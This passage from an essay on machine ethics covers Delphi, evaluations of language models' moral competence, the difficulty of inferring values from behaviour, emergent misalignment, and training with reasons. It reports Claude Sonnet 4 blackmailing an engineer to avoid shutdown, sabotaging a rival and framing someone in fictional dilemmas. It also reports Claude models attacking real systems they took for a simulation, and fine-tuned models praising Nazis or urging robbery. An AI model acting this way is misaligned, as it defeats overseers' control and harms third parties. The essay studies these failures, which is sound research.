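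To build Delphi, the researchers took a language model already trained to answer common-sense questions and trained it further on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Each example paired a situation or statement with a verdict such as "it's rude". The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), reports that crowdworkers judged 92.8% of Delphi's answers to unseen examples correct. GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% with examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples.

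That comparison favours Delphi because it had learned the style of answer in this collection. In a separate measurement, Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, or fewer than 2,000, so it must have learned much of what it needed from its earlier training on text.

Extra context often changed Delphi's verdict in the way a person would expect. It called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of ignoring a phone call from one's boss, which Delphi rated bad on workdays but justifiable during a meeting.

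Jiang and colleagues tested this ability with 259 situations of varying complexity. When they added context to a simple situation, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, but by the right amount only 74.5% of the time. As with the taxi routes, the variety of the training examples mattered more than their number. Training on a mixture of simple examples and examples with added context produced 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for a set of simple examples seven times as large.

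Other changes of verdict made less sense. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi found it reasonable to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, okay to spend $15,000 or even $15 million, and wasteful to spend $15 billion. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?*, Delphi judged becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Visitors to the public website soon got racist and sexist answers, and answers in favour of genocide. The researchers themselves give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as the kind of question that Delphi gets wrong but people rarely do. Adding a benefit to the end of a sentence seems to have affected Delphi's verdict much as the watermark affected the horse recogniser's.

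To measure bias, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities. This gave 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. The rate was about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as homeless people, and zero for gender and sexual orientation. When the wording changed from "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original disagreement may therefore have reflected how the world treats poor people rather than how it should treat them. Delphi was also much more accurate about some customs than others. It classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive.

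### What the rules added

Rawls later argued that principles of justice should also correct people's judgements, which can be prejudiced. Jiang and colleagues tried two corrections in this spirit. For the first, they paid people to correct the wrong answers Delphi had given to 78,131 questions from visitors, many of them about race, gender or religion. Adding the corrected answers to the training data produced Delphi+, which disagreed with 0.7% of the human-rights statements, compared with 1.3% for Delphi.

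The second system combined Delphi with written rules. It judges a situation such as "shooting a bear to save your child" in four steps.

1. It paraphrases the situation and splits it into parts, such as "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. Delphi gives a verdict on the whole, on each paraphrase and on each part.
3. Rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", supply further verdicts.
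4. A program finds which verdicts conflict, sets aside those that fit worst with the rest, and derives an overall answer.

Letting rules override Delphi's verdicts raised accuracy by 3.7% on morally charged questions that visitors had used to make Delphi fail, and lowered it by 2.0% on ordinary examples. The Dreyfus brothers would have expected something like this. They thought that experts fall back on principles in strange cases, where intuition gives no guidance, and that principles are cruder than intuition in other cases. Clark's suggestion remains untested, however, because Delphi learned nothing from the rules.

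*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) criticises the whole premise of Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues described as a model of how people judge, not of how they ought to. The critics answer that any moral judgement is a claim about what ought to be, so a machine that makes such judgements reinforces norms whatever its makers intended. They add that a diverse collection of judgements will contain contradictions, so a system that adopted them all would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues agree that Delphi is not fit to guide anyone's daily decisions.

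Delphi's 92.8% measures agreement with a particular group of people, so a network could raise that figure by learning their prejudices. Delphi is good evidence for Churchland's claim that a network can learn from examples which cases people treat as alike, and equally good evidence for the objection that such learning preserves whatever was wrong with the examples.

### Better advice than an ethicist's?

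Delphi gave verdicts of a few words, but current language models give long explanations. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the advice in The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Downes describes another study in which people rated a model's moral reasoning above that of humans on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. He cautions that the study mainly tested whether people could tell which answers came from a machine.

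These ratings show that the advice is not obviously foolish, and that readers might well take it. But high ratings could reflect good prose rather than good judgement. A columnist has to entertain readers, whereas developers have trained models to produce answers that raters like, and a calm, balanced answer may seem wiser than a witty one that is right. The raters also judged the advice before anyone had followed it.

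Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026) argues that the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, and invites doubters to test one with their own dilemmas. This is plausible for dilemmas that someone has already written out clearly, but writing them out clearly also takes some moral judgement.

### Noticing what matters

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that most tests check only whether a model's answers match human ones. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* adds that the tests use different definitions of moral competence and so lead to different conclusions about what models can do.

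In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues graded models' moral reasoning as well as their verdicts. They scored whether a model picked out the morally relevant features of a case, weighed them, explained why they mattered and reached a coherent judgement. They also scored whether it identified when it needed more information. The Dreyfus brothers had similarly written that an ethical expert torn between two responses tries to find out more until one becomes compelling.

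The researchers compared six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On the short dilemmas that most tests use, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. They then wrote new cases that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant detail, and on these several models did significantly worse than people.

A standard dilemma has already picked out most of the facts that matter. The trolley problem, for example, mentions a runaway trolley, the people on each track and a lever, and nearly all of these details are relevant. A nurse on a ward has to notice, among a hundred other things, that a patient's daughter always answers for him. The second experiment came closer to testing this kind of noticing, and suggests that the models had learned to discuss moral problems better than they had learned to spot them. More recent models may do better. Even with better models,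 though, grading a written explanation would not establish that the reasoning in it produced the verdict. When Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, which was not the method it had used.

### Right answers for the right reasons

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, 2026), by Haas, Bridgers and Manzini of Google DeepMind and several colleagues, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, but it is competent only if it produces them "based on morally relevant considerations". A model that repeats a sound answer from its training text performs well but may not be competent. Haas et al. argue that competence better predicts how a model will behave in future. UAB, one co-author's university, gives the allocation of organs for transplant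 as a decision for which this would matter.

The paper calls for both adversarial and confirmatory tests. Adversarial tests are meant to expose a model that gets the right answers in the wrong way, and confirmatory tests are meant to find positive evidence that a model is using the relevant considerations. In the transplant case, a tester might first change a patient's chance of surviving the operation, which ought to affect the decision, and then change only the patient's name or the order of the list, which ought not to. A model with a stored answer might respond to neither change, and one that relies on wording might respond to both. The cases would also have to be new to the model.

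A model that passed the test might still have learned only that testers tend to vary survival rates. The evidence would be stronger if survival rates also affected its answers in unfamiliar settings, and stronger still if researchers could find and alter the mechanism inside the network, as Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge require.

Such tests are harder to design for morality than for arithmetic. Haas and colleagues point out that many considerations bear on a moral decision, some of them not moral, and that their relevance depends on context. A person's age may matter for a transplant but not for a job application. Someone therefore has to judge what is relevant before the test. They also argue that models used worldwide need a standard that allows for moral pluralism. A single answer key would not provide one, as Delphi's verdict on eating with the left hand illustrates. The paper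 is a research plan, so it leaves open how well current models would do.

### A moral compass

Collins and Thorne hold that people build a moral compass in ways that language models cannot. They refer to Collins's 2024 paper on the sociology of knowledge for the argument, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Parents call a rattle a rattle every time. The baby learns that the world is stable and that some names for things are true and others false.
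2. This sense of truth is the first building block of morality.
3. The family can teach it because it restricts what the child hears. Unusual values exist, but in a stable society they remain at the margins.
4. A language model starts with the internet, where every opinion is present and nothing reliably marks the ones a society lives by.
5. It therefore acquires no moral compass, and its developers have to add a substitute afterwards.

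The evidence for this is thin. Collins says he is speculating about how babies learn truth. He also draws a parallel with the small, trusting groups of physicists he studied. The rest of his evidence is the behaviour of chatbots. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One had errors in its title and date, one apparently did not exist, and two were altered versions of other people's titles. He also cites OpenAI's report that an early GPT-4 gave advice on making a bomb and that the later version refused.

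An invented book title shows that a model was unreliable, but not that a childhood would have prevented the error. The argument also overstates how disordered the internet is. People disagree online about many things, but rarely about what to call a rattle, and most of them condemn cruelty to children. Collins himself says in a note that it is safe to assume many societies share basic moral categories. If so, their writing should contain those categories too, and Delphi's results suggest that a network can learn many of them.

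Later correction does not by itself distinguish a model from a child, since parents correct children constantly. Collins replies that a child already has a sense of truth and consistency for the corrections to build on. He does not rule out machines acquiring this sense, but he thinks they would need something like an upbringing in a family, with speech and objects as well as text. He thinks the technology for this is within reach, and he finds it hard to see how anything else could work.

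*More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge* (2026), which Collins wrote with Thorne and two others, extends the argument to 13 kinds of failure, with an example of each. One of its main ideas, as summarised in Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), is that people acquire a "classroom sensibility" early on, a feeling for when the evidence is good enough and when to admit that they do not know. Language models instead have a "response imperative", and answer whether or not they have a reliable basis for doing so. One example can establish that a failure happens, but not how often or why. Tests like the one by Kilov and colleagues, which score whether a model notices that it needs more information, could measure how strongly models tend to answer regardless. If a model with no upbringing learned to hold back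 as reliably as people do, Collins would need a different explanation.

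## What does learning by demonstration mean for aligning AI with human values?

If values are practical knowledge, nobody can list them in full. Developers could instead train a network on many examples of good conduct.

A demonstration shows only what somebody did. The learner still has to work out what the person wanted, whether the act was right and why, and where else the lesson applies.

### The same acts fit different values

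Suppose a woman eats cake every evening, and a household robot is supposed to learn her values by watching her. The table gives four accounts of her behaviour.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | Picks what she wants most | Eats cake | Buy more cake |
| To lose weight | Gives in to whatever is in front of her | Eats cake | Keep cake out of the house |
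| To avoid cake | Always picks what she wants least | Eats cake | Keep cake out of the house |
| Nothing | Eats cake regardless | Eats cake | Nothing in particular |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores each action by how much the person values it, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and lapses. An observer sees only the result:

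planner(values) = behaviour

For any behaviour and any values, some planner connects the two. Watching for longer does not help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. Any complete account of the woman's values and planner determines her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. The account in which she wants nothing and just does what she does is barely longer than that description, which makes it one of the simplest available. A sensible account would also have to record how strongly cake tempts her, and when. Choosing the simplest account doesn't distinguish her values from their opposites either, because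 reversing both the values and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

The point about opposites is proved for any reasonable programming language. The arguments that a sensible account is longer are less formal, because nobody has precisely defined what counts as a sensible account.

People still judge one another's wishes and weaknesses all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a lapse. If the woman sighs, says she shouldn't and throws half the cake away, most onlookers will decide she is struggling with a diet. They assume people usually mean such remarks, though nothing in her behaviour proves it.

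Pretraining could give a network many of these assumptions, because novels and advice columns are full of people working out what somebody really wants. This is a good practical reply to the theorem, since a language model starts with more than a preference for simplicity. But while a network can learn from text how people interpret one another, its developers still have to decide whether it should act on those interpretations, and whose to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

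Developers already make one such assumption when they train on human ratings. The formula in InstructGPT's reward model assumes that raters usually choose the answer they value more and sometimes make random mistakes. If the mistakes follow a pattern, as when raters favour flattery, the reward model learns that bias as if it were one of the raters' values.

### Narrow lessons with wide effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then sometimes behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis, lying about facts or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on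 eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Neither set made the models misbehave broadly. The researchers suggested that the flawed code caused this misbehavior only when it implied that its author meant harm.

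Later work has weakened this contrast. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the classroom version, then asked the usual test questions with a note about preparing class materials. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never without the note. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. In a much smaller model, Nadaf found that classroom code led to misaligned answers at least as often as unexplained flawed code did.

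The effect is well established. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it at OpenAI by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect, even without bad examples to copy.

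Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity before and after the training. The training had strengthened a pattern that was also active when the network processed text by or about morally dubious characters. Adding this "toxic persona" pattern to a model without the training made it misbehave, and subtracting it from a misaligned model largely stopped the misbehaviour. On this account, pretraining teaches a network to imitate many kinds of people, and a narrow set of bad examples makes it imitate one of the worse ones. Nadaf's results fit this account. He found a related structure in a model before any bad training, and when he blocked it throughout the training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But the model then also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the examples.

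Another explanation concerns the training process. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a network can learn to give bad advice on only one subject, but that a general habit of giving bad advice is more stable and efficient. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) finds that a network's internal activity on the test questions before training partly predicts how well aligned its answers are afterwards.

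Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, consider the cause still open because the explanations have been tested on different data and models. They also say that reported rates depend heavily on the questions and on the AI model that judges the answers. When they tested eight models on eight kinds of misconduct, models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in different ways.

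Networks, like Oakeshott's apprentices, learn more than they are taught, but developers cannot yet predict what else they will learn. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes a survey, taken before emergent misalignment was known, in which experts failed to predict it.

The best reply is that the effects of good examples generalize too. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They trained it on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half good responses to one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal activity. The trained models also became safer on other kinds of request. Even the least successful version gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often.

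That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach values by example, but it does not make the spread predictable. Del Pinal and colleagues wrote their good responses to fit four different ethical outlooks. The outlook based on virtue produced the safest model when the examples covered every kind of harmful request, but the one based on consequences did so when they covered only harassment. A developer who chose an outlook by testing it on familiar cases could therefore choose the wrong one for unfamiliar cases.

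### Examples with and without reasons

A network might learn what good people do without learning why, and then act wrongly in situations where their reasons would call for different behavior. Developers have tried to prevent this by teaching networks written principles and explanations as well as examples.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) was an early attempt to teach a model the standard directly. OpenAI argued that a model learning from labelled examples has to infer the standard behind them, which takes a lot of data and leaves the model unsure about borderline cases.

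1. The developers gave a model a request together with the relevant part of OpenAI's written safety policy, and the model reasoned about the policy before answering.
2. They removed the policy from the request and trained the model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it learned to recall the policy unprompted.
3. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward model that could read the policy.

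The resulting model, o1, was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that sounded harmful. But o1 also reasoned at length before answering and GPT-4o did not, so the comparison cannot show how much the written policy contributed.

Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had replaced the simple list of principles it had used to train Claude with a "constitution" that explains why Claude should act in certain ways. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) comes closest to a direct test of Oakeshott's claim in the moral case. It describes experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it could sabotage a rival's research or frame someone for a crime.

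The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. The researchers generated about 10,000 of these examples and removed any in which the assistant misbehaved. For a second version, they instructed the assistant to think carefully about its ethical position when answering, then deleted the instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both versions, but in the second it more often explained its values and reasons. The table gives the average rate of misconduct after each kind of training.

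| Further training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| The same with nearly three times as much data | About 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

The advice in the last row took only 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the row above. It was also less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only discussed it, so the improvement is less likely to be specific to that test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct, whereas training on good conduct in similar dilemmas had mostly improved results on those dilemmas.

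Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of which involved blackmail. A large collection of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. This experiment was separate from the one on advice and had a different starting point, so the results can't be used to compare the two methods. It seemed to the researchers that principles can teach more than demonstrations alone, and that combining them works best.

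These results count against the hope that showing a model good conduct is enough. The model learned rather little from thousands of examples of correct actions until the examples included reasons. The results better fit Clark's view that moral skill depends on both trained know-how and talk about it. They are also compatible to some extent with Oakeshott's view, since a master working alongside a pupil is seldom silent and may well explain a decision without stating a general rule.

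The results do not vindicate Rationalism either. The model received the reasons as part of worked examples, so the results do not test rules against practice. The most important step in preparing the advice was the final revision, when Claude reread each conversation beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Someone or something had to apply the text to each case, and Ryle's regress shows that no further text can do that.

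It is less certain that the model learned the reasons themselves. It may instead have learned to imitate the kind of character who gives reasons, and such characters usually behave well. Del Pinal and colleagues similarly found that most models trained on answers written to fit an ethical outlook then tended to endorse general statements of that outlook. To separate the two possibilities, researchers could pair the same good actions with fluent reasons that do not support them. If misconduct fell just as far, the content of the reasons would not explain the improvement.

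### A record of one moment

Any network trained on examples may learn the faults in them, as Delphi did. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of the internal patterns that cause emergent misalignment. The text connected with these patterns included recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude's blackmail had a similar source. When its safety training did not cover a situation, the model may have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in science fiction. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

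People who live within a tradition can change it. Someone objects that a custom is cruel, others defend it, and in time the custom may lose its defenders. A network trained on the writing of 1800 would have had arguments for and against slavery in its training data, but nothing in that data would have shown which side later generations would take.

Developers can retrain a model when views change, and this can take little data. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on flawed code. But the earlier training may still affect behavior that the usual tests don't cover. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on flawed code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when they asked it to format its answers like code, 0.41% were misaligned,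 about ten times the rate for ordinary questions.

Mixing good and bad examples left much more misalignment than this. When a fifth of the examples contained flawed code, GPT-4o behaved well on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time if it had to format them like code. In a simpler version of the experiment, the researchers trained models on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish or seafood. The models answered general questions safely, but one of them gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests from a user who was bored on a fishing trip. Real collections of human conduct also mix good and bad examples, so a model may learn both a community's faults and when people display them.

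Retraining also needs someone to decide what counts as a correction. Members of a living tradition argue about this, whereas a developer chooses which objections enter the training data. Continued feedback from users would involve more people, but it can also teach sycophancy. If another model gives the feedback, subliminal learning can pass on traits that nobody intended. Feedback may also become less independent if people start taking moral advice from models, because their later writing and ratings will partly repeat that advice. Retraining on it could then strengthen old judgements instead of correcting them.

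A model could itself contribute to the correction. The most effective instructions in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment were for the assistant to object to rules it found unjust, argue for changing them and leave the final decision to humans. An assistant that did this well might help people notice faults in their own practice. Retraining can keep a model up to date, but only if people keep making and disputing moral judgements for themselves.

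### A test with mixed signals

Real situations can test a model's judgement in ways its developers did not plan. During four cybersecurity exercises, Claude models broke into real outside systems. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines what went wrong.

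In July, the company had treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models repeatedly described their surroundings as a simulation in their written reasoning. By September it no longer accepted that explanation. It concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, by interpreting the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, by being willing to risk harm to complete a task.

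Like the woman's cake, the same acts had two possible explanations. Either the model was careful but held a false belief, or it was reckless and found the belief convenient. Researchers could investigate further because a model's work, unlike a person's evening, can be rerun with different evidence. They showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, the same outputs from its surroundings without the work that led to them. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. They also edited the original record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

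Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model eventually realised that its surroundings were real and stopped, but in most reruns it continued.

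In these cases, the models failed to notice a mistake or to tell when an instruction no longer applied. A person with practical knowledge should be able to do both. The cases do not show that learning from examples caused the failures, because the models had also been trained extensively with reinforcement learning. Anthropic looked for a cause in the training and found no single cause.

Its tests before release had not revealed misconduct this serious, and none had combined signs of a simulation with signs of reality in an exercise that had no permitted solution. The company has since built such an exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning also reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which may explain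 part of the improvement. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% is a poor guide to what they would do in a real system.
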